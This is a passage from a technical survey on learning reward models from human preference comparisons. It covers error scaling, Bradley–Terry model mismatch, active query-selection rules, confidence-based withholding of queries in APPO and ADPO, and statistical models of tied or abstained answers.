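Errors in the reward matter only if they change a decision, such as which of two answers to prefer. Suppose the true reward gaps between random pairs of answers and the errors in the estimated gaps are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations s and e, respectively. The model misranks a pair when the error has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude.

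Divide each quantity by its own standard deviation and plot the two as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Misranked pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(e/s), so out of the full circle of 2π

share of pairs misranked = arctan(e/s) / π.

| Queries | e/s | Pairs misranked | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 25% | 29% |
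| 4n | 0.5 | 14.8% | 11% |
| 16n | 0.25 | 7.8% | 3% |
| 64n | 0.125 | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Halving the misranked share takes roughly four times as many queries. The multiple is 4.1 when the share starts at 7.8%, but it rises to almost six when the share starts at 25%, because the arctangent flattens out when errors are large.

The risk of misranking any one pair with a clear gap falls much faster than the overall share of misranked pairs, which falls slowly because some pairs are always closer together than the current error. Misranking these close pairs does little harm, as the last column shows. It gives the share of the benefit of always picking the better answer, rather than a random one, that is lost to the model's errors. This share is 1 − 1/√(1 + (e/s)²), and once errors are small it falls about fourfold each time the queries quadruple. A reward model with 85% accuracy can therefore deliver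 almost 90% of the benefit when it chooses between two random answers. Training a policy instead selects extreme answers, for which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a different law, with a √log M term.

If s = 1, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.21 and e² is about 5d/n. The first row of the table then needs about five queries per feature, and the third about 80. According to Liu and colleagues, the LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters represents an answer with 4,096 features, so reaching the third row's 7.8% would take about 330,000 comparisons. But Pukdee and colleagues reached 82% accuracy with only 10,000 comparisons, using features from a similar language model. One likely reason is that the features of real answers vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions. Less noisy labels may also have helped.

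The calculation assumes that errors are independent of the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound without this assumption, using the fact that every misranked pair has either a gap below some threshold k or an error above k. If we know only that e/s = 0.25 and that the gaps are Gaussian, this reasoning limits the misranked share to about 62%, compared with 7.8% in the table. Their simulations do support the importance of near-ties. When they spread the rewards more evenly without changing the order, accuracy rose, mostly with small samples and on the closest pairs.

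### What changes with a neural reward model

A neural reward model violates the first assumption, that the features are known, because it learns them from the same comparisons. Zhu and colleagues extended their guarantee to nonlinear rewards, but the result has an error term that does not vanish as n grows. Sun and Shen (2024) improved on this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, establishing a convergence rate for deep networks that take a language model's features as input. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives tighter error bounds when annotators' preferences are clear.

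In practice, error may shrink much more slowly than the square-root rate. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated comparisons from a known reward function. When they increased the number of comparisons 1,024-fold, from 128 to 131,072, its typical reward error fell only from 0.24 to 0.10. The square-root rate would predict a 32-fold reduction. This may be partly because the true rewards lay between −1 and 1, which kept the error fairly small even with few comparisons.

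Another assumption is that all annotators share one reward function. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The best-fitting reward scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for every pair, however many people answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into the part due to distinctions that its features miss and the part due to preferences that no single reward can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more cycles.

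In the experiments, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. This probably reflects imperfect fitting, since a perfectly fitted model could ignore extra features and do no worse.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also fail when everyone agrees on the order. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula requires 88% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no reward function matches all three percentages. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mismatch for a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It proves that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to the formula. It also shows that accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 ×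 excess loss), so an excess loss of 0.00125 guarantees accuracy within five percentage points of the best.

Pukdee and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the formula was correct. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, so the mismatch mainly hurt calibration, which matters for deferral and withheld queries.

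A wrong noise model can also change which policy appears best. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that if the formula linking rewards to choices is unknown, comparisons may not determine the best policy, even when there are only two candidates. The same can happen if annotators never make mistakes. If an annotator always prefers A to B and B to C, the learner can infer their order but not how far apart their rewards are, so it can't tell whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. Some noise in the answers is useful because how often people disagree indicates how large the difference in reward is.

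Errors may also concentrate where annotators are unreliable. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two reward functions that differ only in contexts where the feedback is misleading. A learner with a limited number of queries can't reliably tell them apart unless it can identify those contexts and direct queries there.

Any of these mismatches can leave an error that more queries of the same kind don't remove. Suppose this error is independent of the sampling error and has a standard deviation of 0.2s. If the sampling error starts at 0.5s, 16 times as many queries cut the share of misranked pairs from 15.7% to 7.4%, and even unlimited queries would only cut it to 6.3%. Without the mismatch, 16 times as many queries would cut the share from 14.8% to 4.0%.

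## Rules for choosing a query or withholding it

A learner that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers can learn much faster than one that fixes all its queries in advance. The best case is a single unknown number and an annotator who never makes mistakes. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that must learn its user's preferred speed for it, between 0 and 10 metres per second.

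Suppose a user's ideal speed is between 0 and 10 m/s, and the user always prefers the option closer to it. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s then shows whether the ideal is below or above 5, which halves the range. Ten queries that each halve the remaining range narrow it about a thousandfold, to about 0.01 m/s. Ten queries with evenly spaced cut-offs fixed in advance would narrow it only elevenfold, and ten with random cut-offs about sixfold on average.

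Noise reduces this advantage. If the user gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the same precision takes at least 19 questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes also become more common as the cut-off approaches the ideal. Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal speed. A user whose ideal is 6 m/s will pick 5.1 over 4.9 only 60% of the time, but will almost always pick 8 over 2. Both pairs test whether the ideal is above 5, so the robot can choose how hard to make the question.

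Even with easy pairs, the error eventually shrinks only at the square-root rate from the previous section. If the ideal is 5 m/s and the options in each pair are 2 m/s apart, a pair centred on the ideal gives 4 units of Fisher information, while pairs with random midpoints between 1 and 9 m/s give 0.5 on average. Random selection therefore needs about eight times as many answers to reach the same precision. That ratio stays fixed, whereas with perfect answers the advantage of choosing queries grows with every question.

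### How the rules score a query

Most acquisition rules start with several reward functions that fit the answers so far, such as the members of an ensemble or samples from a probability distribution. For each candidate query, the learner calculates the probability that the person prefers option A under each reward function, then combines these probabilities into a score. The table shows four rules applied to invented queries, with four equally likely reward functions. Entropy and information gain are in bits.

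| Candidate pair | Chance of choosing A | Disagreement | Predictive entropy | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly identical clips | 45%, 45%, 55%, 55% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Even split | 2%, 2%, 98%, 98% | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| One dissenter | 2%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
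| Obvious choice | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |

**Ensemble disagreement** is the variance of the ensemble's predicted chances, the model-uncertainty part of the decomposition in the first section. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017.

**Predictive entropy** averages the chances first and then measures how uncertain the average is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

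This score is highest when the average is 50%, whatever the reason, so it is the same for the top three pairs even though an answer about the identical clips would be useless.

**Volume removal** gives every reward function a weight. After an answer, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that reward function. If the average probability of A is p, the expected loss of total weight is 2p(1 − p). With perfect answers, the lost weight belongs to reward functions that the answer has ruled out. But if the two clips are identical, every reward function loses half its weight. This removes half the volume, yet rescaling the weights to add up to 1 returns them to their previous values.

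Bıyık and colleagues proved that no query scores higher under volume removal than a useless one that compares identical trajectories. For K options, the expected volume removed is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each option's average chance of being chosen. These chances add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. Identical trajectories make them equal under every reward function. Volume removal had worked well in earlier studies, and the paper attributes this to imperfect optimization, since the search often stopped at a local optimum that was more informative than the global one. With two options, volume removal always ranks queries in the same order as predictive entropy, because both depend only on how close the average chance is to 50%.

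**Information gain** subtracts the noise:

information gain = H(average chance) − average of H(chance under each reward function).

Bıyık and colleagues describe the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the human's. For the even split, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit. The human's is 0.14 bits, because a user with any of the four reward functions would find the choice easy, so the gain is 0.86 bits. For identical clips, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

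Information gain and disagreement usually favour similar queries, but information gain gives more weight to differences between predictions near 0% or 100%. If two reward functions predict 1% and 21%, their predictions have the same variance as predictions of 40% and 60%, but the information gain is about three times as large (0.089 bits against 0.029). The information-gain rule needs samples of plausible reward functions, which are hard to draw when a neural network has many parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces PreferenceEKF, a method that makes this sampling practical.

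**D-optimal design** works with the Fisher information matrix from the previous section. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the rule maximizes the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. If M is the information so far, a new query with feature differences x multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) xᵀ M⁻¹ x.

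The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the answer is most uncertain, and xᵀ M⁻¹ x is larger when the options differ in features that earlier queries have barely tested. Suppose M holds 100 units of information about one feature and 1 unit about another. If both answers are equally likely, a query that varies only the well-tested feature by one unit increases the determinant of M by 0.25%, while one that varies only the other feature by one unit increases it by 25%. A-optimal design instead minimizes the average variance of the weights. *Dual Active Learning* criticizes earlier designs that omit the p(1 − p) factor and so treat queries with predictable answers as being as informative as those with uncertain answers. A review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), considers Fisher information a well-grounded basis for choosing preference queries.

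### Easy questions in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching around obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of true reward weights and simulated the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. They used each rule to choose queries from 500,000 candidate pairs, then measured the average cosine alignment between the true weights and 100 samples from the learner's posterior distribution.

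Choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not the simulated user could answer "about equal". The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on the information-gain questions, particularly early on. They made only slightly fewer mistakes on these than on randomly selected questions, so much of the difference in mistakes between the two methods came from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

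The "about equal" option (whose formula is in the next section) helped both rules. It improved volume removal partly because a query comparing identical trajectories no longer scored highest. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks but hardly changed it in the linear system. The option still helped when the learner didn't know how large a difference each user could perceive.

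In the user study, 15 people took part in the driving and tossing tasks and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions per task in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question. After each question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

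Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced significantly more indistinguishable pairs in the driving and tossing tasks. At the end of these two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimized for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The study shows that information gain beats volume removal, which has a known defect, but it had no random baseline, so it can't show how many human answers active selection saves.

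### When to stop asking

Information gain also suggests when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each query Q a cost c(Q), which can reflect the time it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret, and choose the query with the largest value of

information gain − c(Q).

The robot stops asking questions when even the best query has a negative value. For example, the session ends if the best remaining question is worth 0.05 bits and the penalty for asking it is equivalent to 0.08 bits.

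To apply the rule, someone has to set a threshold for how much information, in bits, a question must be expected to provide to be worth asking. The researchers used 100 simulated users to find the threshold at which questioning would stop once alignment had levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. Questioning stopped close to the best point in every task, both with a fixed threshold and with one that favoured pairs differing mainly in a single feature. With real people, nobody can observe alignment with the true reward, so the threshold has to come from simulations or judgement.

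The paper's proof that stopping at this point is optimal compares only sequences of questions fixed in advance. Suppose four reward functions, A1, A2, B1 and B2, are equally likely. The robot can ask whether the letter is A or B, which the user gets wrong 3% of the time, or it can ask "Is it A1?" or "Is it B1?", which the user always gets right. Each question alone yields about 0.81 bits, so at a cost of 0.85 per question the robot stops immediately. But if it asks about the letter first, it can use the answer to choose which number to ask about, and that second question yields almost a full bit. Together the two questions yield 1.81 bits at a total cost of 1.70.

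The same problem affects the paper's guarantee for choosing one question at a time. Under that guarantee, this approach gets at least 95% as much information as the best sequence if it uses about three times as many questions. Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, cite a later paper for the claim that no guarantee for the rule is known. Choosing one question at a time may still work well, as it did in the simulations.

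### Are near-ties worth asking about?

Near-ties seem to be the best queries because annotators' answers are least predictable when two items are equally good, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that people also find these questions the hardest. Defining "near-tie" precisely largely resolves this disagreement, because two items can have similar rewards without being similar.

Suppose answers differ in accuracy and brevity, and the true weight on each is 1. For three pairs of answers, the table gives the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the sum of the information about each weight.

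| Difference in accuracy and brevity | Reward gap | p(1 − p) | Sum of squared differences | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 0.0003 | 32 | 0.011 |

In the first pair, one answer is two units more accurate and the other is two units better on brevity. This pair is 800 times as informative as the pair of almost identical answers. Even the pair in which one answer is far better on both counts is about four times as informative as the almost identical pair. The best query therefore compares answers with similar predicted rewards but very different features.

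Whether the (2, −2) pair is an easy question depends on what the learner still doesn't know about the weights. If the true weights are exactly equal, an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. Early on, however, the plausible weights might be (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). A user with either set has an 88% chance of picking the answer that suits them, and the information gain is 0.47 bits. Later, when the plausible weights are (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05), that chance drops to 55% and the gain to 0.007 bits. This fits the simulations, in which information gain reduced mistakes most in the early queries.

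Queries with balanced rewards measure only the relative importance of features, which is usually enough for ranking. For example, however many times annotators compare the (2, −2) pair, their answers reveal the difference between the two weights but not their sum. To learn how large reward gaps are, and so how confident to be, the learner also needs pairs with a moderate gap. D-optimal design accounts for this because the determinant stays at zero until the queries cover both directions, while a rule that maximized the trace could keep selecting the same trade-off.

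### Learning what the reward is for

All of these rules aim to learn the reward function itself, but some of its parameters may hardly matter. Ellis and colleagues point out that information gain treats a parameter that affects only a few behaviours the same as one that affects most of them. Their alternative lets the designer choose a measure f of how well two reward functions agree, such as whether they rank behaviours alike. For each possible answer to a query, the learner averages f over pairs of the reward functions that would remain plausible. It then asks the query with the highest expected agreement. If f compares rankings, the learner needs no more queries once all plausible reward functions give the same ranking, even if their parameters still differ. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a reward function's probability given the answers.

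The designer can also measure agreement on the behaviours that will matter in use. In one experiment, simulated users judged where a Sawyer robot arm should place a spoon to feed a patient, but the learned reward was for a different arm, a Jaco. Over 100 runs, all three versions of the rule that measured agreement on the Jaco's behaviour beat information gain.

Ellis and colleagues also describe a maximum-regret rule, which Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed in 2020. The learner looks for two plausible reward functions whose best trajectories each score poorly under the other function, then asks the user to choose between those trajectories. This targets the mistakes that would lose the most reward, but the learner has to be able to find the best trajectory for any reward function.

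A similar problem arises when the learner trains a policy while still asking queries. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that queries chosen to improve the reward model overall may not improve the policy. For example, a query about a robot's clumsy early behaviour can reveal a lot about the reward but be useless once the robot no longer behaves that way. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore choose queries by both model uncertainty and relevance to the current policy, and use clustering to remove near-duplicates.

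Query selection can also magnify an annotator's biases. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that an AI judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over the pairs an acquisition rule picks. For example, a judge might overrate long answers to coding questions and underrate long answers to medical ones. A random sample could leave the average weight on length about right, but a rule that picks mostly coding questions would push it up. Calibrating the judge on ordinary pairs doesn't solve this, so the paper's method accounts for the judge's likely errors when choosing queries.

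### Withholding queries when the learner is confident

An acquisition rule ranks candidates, but a learner can also decide whether to query each pair as it arrives. Ji, He and Gu (2025) developed two such methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization) has a mathematical guarantee, and ADPO (Active Direct Preference Optimization) is a practical version for language models.

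In APPO, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each round starts with a prompt, and the learner picks one answer at random for comparison. It then looks for the answer with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the random one, meaning the estimated reward gap plus an allowance for uncertainty. The learner asks for a preference only if

√(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x) > Γ,

where x is the difference between the two answers' features, Σ is a small starting matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over all earlier queries, and Γ is a threshold. If only one feature varies, always by one unit, the left side is about 0.1 after 100 queries. With Γ = 0.1, the learner then stops asking about that feature. The estimated reward gap doesn't appear in the test, so the model can't become confident about unfamiliar features merely by predicting a large gap.

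Ji and colleagues proved that the number of queries is at most Õ(d²/Δ²), where d is the number of features and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Δ is the smallest gap in reward, over all prompts, between the best answer and any worse one. When Δ is large, the learner can identify the best answer with less precise estimates, so it needs fewer queries. Halving Δ or doubling the number of features quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so after some point the learner can handle any number of prompts without another query.

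The assumption that Δ is above zero is strong, because with many possible answers some are likely to be almost as good as the best. Ji and colleagues reply that people can't tell such answers apart, so the learner may treat them all as best. Setting APPO's threshold also requires knowing Δ in advance. They suggest trying several values, but that could take extra queries.

The bound is also far too large to be a practical number of queries for a language model. The smallest reward gap in the UltraFeedback dataset is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. With 4,096 features, d²/Δ² is then almost 7 billion, before including constants and logarithms.

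### Using the model's own labels

ADPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began. ADPO requests a label when the implied reward gap between two answers is at most γ. Otherwise it trains on the model's own predicted preference, called a pseudo-label. With γ = 1.3, it requests a label when the model's predicted chance that the first answer is preferred is between 21% and 79%.

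At the start of training every implied gap is zero, so ADPO queries nearly every pair. In the first 50 steps it labelled only 24 of about 3,200 pairs itself, but by step 950 it had labelled 43,904 of about 60,800. The table compares methods on the same language model, Zephyr-Beta, by average score on three benchmarks of reasoning and truthfulness. AE-DPO, a rival method, measures model uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and recording how much its output varies.

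| Method | Labels requested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 62,000 | 62.80 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.90 |
| AE-DPO | 28,000 | 63.28 |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 |

ADPO scored three points higher than DPO with about a quarter of the labels. On another model, Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO scored 67.24 with 3,652 labels, while DPO scored 64.67 with 6,751. These labels came from existing datasets, so the experiment simulated the saving without involving annotators.

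The gain seems to come mostly from the pseudo-labels and much less from the choice of queries. Without pseudo-labels, ADPO matched DPO with 45% fewer labels, but DPO's scores had almost stopped rising after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the benchmark, so 34,000 randomly chosen labels might have done just as well. AE-DPO used fewer labels than this version of ADPO and scored slightly higher, which suggests that the size of the predicted gap is not an especially good guide to which labels are worth collecting.

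The benchmarks are also a weak measure of how well the model learned people's preferences. Most of ADPO's advantage on Zephyr-Beta came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where it scored 52.25 against DPO's 45.15. When an AI judge scored answers to open-ended prompts, ADPO scored slightly lower than DPO on Zephyr-Beta (7.20 against 7.41 out of 10 on one benchmark) but higher on Zephyr-Gemma.

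### What if the learner is confidently wrong?

Withholding queries can hide a learner's mistakes, depending on how the learner defines confidence. The next table applies three tests of confidence to invented pairs. In the third test, from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the learner asks about a pair if the lower end of the plausible range for the pair's reward gap is below a threshold such as 0.1.

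| Pair | Predicted gap | APPO-style test: ask if uncertainty exceeds 0.5 | ADPO test: ask if gap is at most 1.3 | Range test: ask if lower end is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear winner | 3 ± 0.2 | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| Familiar, near-tie | 0.1 ± 0.2 | withhold | ask | ask |
| Unfamiliar, apparently clear winner | 3 ± 4 | ask | withhold | ask |
| Unfamiliar, apparent near-tie | 0.1 ± 4 | ask | ask | ask |

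ADPO is the most vulnerable of the three. In the third row, the model predicts a large gap on a kind of pair absent from its training data, so ADPO doesn't request a label. It then trains the model on its own prediction, which widens the gap and makes a later query less likely. ADPO also requests labels for familiar near-ties, where more labels would mostly add noise.

APPO avoids both problems if its assumptions hold. In the first version of the paper, Ji, He and Gu (2024) proved that, with high probability, APPO picks the best answer whenever it withholds a query. In those cases, its answer can fall short of the best by at most 2βΓ, where β measures how far the estimated weights may be from the true ones. The threshold keeps this bound below Δ, and every answer other than the best falls short by at least Δ, so APPO's answer must be the best one. The proof applies only if the reward is a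 weighted sum of known features. A neural network may fail to detect that a pair is unfamiliar.

ADPO labels a pair only if it gives the winner at least a 79% chance. Early in training, 85% of these labels agreed with the dataset, but agreement fell to 76% by the end. At this threshold, answer noise alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model disagree with the dataset up to 21% of the time. ADPO's final disagreement was about 24%, so it was somewhat overconfident.

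A simple safeguard is to ask about a random sample of the pairs that the learner would otherwise withhold. For ADPO, a 2% sample would have required about 880 labels and measured the error rate to within three percentage points. This would have shown whether the model's confidence was justified, though it would not have found every rare kind of mistake.

### Asking about what a demonstration left unclear

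Confident mistakes can also come from the data a learner starts with. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from preference queries. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then wrongly infer that distance from people doesn't matter and have to use its first queries to correct that belief.

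One method uses earlier work to sort features into those the robot learned well from demonstrations, those the demonstrations left unclear, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its beliefs about the unclear features, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses queries by ordinary information gain. Because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the unclear features, it picks trajectories that differ in them.

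In simulations with a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, starting from the corrected beliefs improved the true reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with information gain starting from the uncorrected beliefs. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four queries. The corrected beliefs also worked better than a rule that chose queries about the unclear features but left the mistaken beliefs in place. If the sorting step wrongly marks a well-taught feature as unclear, the robot discards good information and starts from worse beliefs.

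The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, corrected beliefs and explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries, and combining them improved it more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers gave participants the goals to pursue and gave the robot the correct list of unclear features instead of making it infer the list.

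Explanations can lower performance if they continue for too long. In simulations where demonstrations had left only one feature unclear, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. A user who attends only to the distance from people no longer shows how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot resolves each feature, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

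## Theory of letting the annotator abstain

Most of the rules in the previous section assume that the annotator picks one of two items. Annotators who find a pair hard to compare may prefer to answer "equal" or "cannot say", but the plain Bradley–Terry model assigns those answers no probability. Learning from such answers requires a model of when people decline to choose.

### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

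Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions from statistics. Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. In their model, the judge perceives the reward gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold. Bıyık and colleagues use the same model for their "about equal" option and call the threshold δ, the smallest difference the person can perceive. If g is the reward gap of A over B, then

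P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − g)]

P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + g)]

P(equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(A) × P(B).

With δ = 0, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the options already there. Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the square root of P(A) × P(B). Together these requirements give

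P(A) : P(equal) : P(B) = exp(g/2) : 2ν : exp(−g/2),

where ν controls how common ties are. The table compares the threshold model at δ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations, with a Davidson model that produces the same number of ties when the two items are equally good. Each cell gives the chances of picking the better item, picking the worse item and answering "equal".

| Reward gap | Forced choice | Threshold model, δ = 1 | Davidson model |
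|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 27%, 27%, 46% | 27%, 27%, 46% |
| 1 | 73%, 27% | 50%, 12%, 38% | 41%, 15%, 43% |
| 2 | 88%, 12% | 73%, 5%, 22% | 57%, 8%, 36% |
| 4 | 98%, 2% | 95%, 1%, 4% | 80%, 1%, 19% |

In the threshold model, a person facing a gap of 2 is right 73% of the time, wrong 5% and undecided 22%. If forced to choose, the person would be right 88% of the time and wrong 12%. Allowing abstention therefore removes 7 mistakes per 100 queries, but also 15 correct answers.

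The two models differ most in how ties affect the remaining answers. At a gap of 2, a forced choice favours the better item by 7.4 to 1, and so do the decided answers in Davidson's model. In the threshold model, the decided answers favour the better item by about 15 to 1, because the threshold removes a larger share of the mistakes than of the correct answers. The benefit of Davidson's approach, according to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), is that ties don't distort the comparison of wins and losses. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends the approach to choices among more than two items.

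Neither model is guaranteed to fit real data. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested ways of handling ties between machine-learning algorithms and found that Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. The paper calls this unexpected. The result is weak evidence about human annotators, whose ties have other causes.

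### How much an "equal" answer reveals

An "equal" answer is evidence that the reward gap is small, but it doesn't rule out a large gap or show which item is better. With δ = 1, people answer "equal" 46% of the time when the gap is 0 and 4% of the time when it is 4. One such answer multiplies the odds of a gap of 0 over a gap of 4 by about 11, and two independent ones multiply them by about 130.

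Fisher information, used above in the theory of comparisons, measures how much this helps. The table gives the information about the gap from one query, assuming the threshold model is correct and the learner knows δ. In the last column, the learner accounts for the threshold when interpreting picks but discards every "equal".

| Reward gap | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed and used | "Equal" allowed but discarded |
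|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 2, the option to abstain nearly doubles the information per query if the learner uses the ties, but cuts it by more than a third if the learner discards them. Ties add little information near a gap of 0 because their frequency peaks there and hardly changes with the gap. They add more at moderate gaps, where each tie suggests that the gap is smaller than the learner might have estimated.

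This fits the previous section's simulations, where discarding "about equal" answers slowed learning in three of four tasks. The option to abstain helped less, though, when the learner didn't know δ in advance.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give an argument for allowing ties that doesn't rely on a threshold. They code "better", "same" and "worse" as 1, 0.5 and 0, and assume that the average code for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If that share is 80%, annotators might say "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. These codes have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a forced choice with the same average. They prove that finer scales lower the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, which gives tighter limits on the error from a small sample. Rademacher complexity measures how easily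 a class of models can fit random noise.

The argument depends on the assumption that a change of scale introduces no bias. This assumption fails under the threshold model if forced choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, at a gap of 2, the codes average 0.84, but 88% of people would pick the better item if forced to choose.

### How shortcuts distort the learned gap

The first section described three ways to keep the plain Bradley–Terry loss: counting a tie as half a win for each side, dropping the tie, or offering no tie option. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that earlier chatbot rankings counted ties as half-wins.

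Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the effect of a forced choice if people who would have said "equal" choose at random. They start from the threshold model and write θ for exp(δ). Even with unlimited data, the learner then arrives at

learned gap = g + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g))].

The added term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], or 0.43 at δ = 1. Counting a tie as half a win for each item gives the same result, since a coin flip gives each item half a win on average. Dropping ties has the opposite effect in the threshold model, because it leaves mostly clear verdicts. The table shows the gap that a plain Bradley–Terry model would learn from unlimited answers to one pair, under the same two tie models.

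| True gap | Threshold model, ties as half-wins | Threshold model, ties dropped | Davidson model, ties as half-wins | Davidson model, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.74 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 4.96 | 2.12 | 4 |

Dropping ties is harmless if Davidson's model describes the annotators, but under another model it inflates a reward gap of 2 by 37%. Under Davidson's model, counting each tie as half a win for each option is worse than dropping it, because this shrinks the same gap by almost half.

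All of these shortcuts still rank the better item higher, so with plenty of data they mainly harm calibration. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite estimates for a well-known set of chatbot comparisons in which about 84% of gaps lie between −0.6 and 2.94. A bias of up to 0.43 is substantial in that range. They propose a correction that inverts their formula, but it requires a value for θ, and forced choices provide little information about θ. They had no large set of human answers with ties, so they tested their approach on ties labelled by AI models.

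The assumption of random choice may be too pessimistic. If forced choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead, people who would have said "equal" at a gap of 2 pick the better item about 68% of the time. Forced choices then provide some information that ties would omit, and training with the plain loss recovers the right gap.

### When "cannot say" carries information

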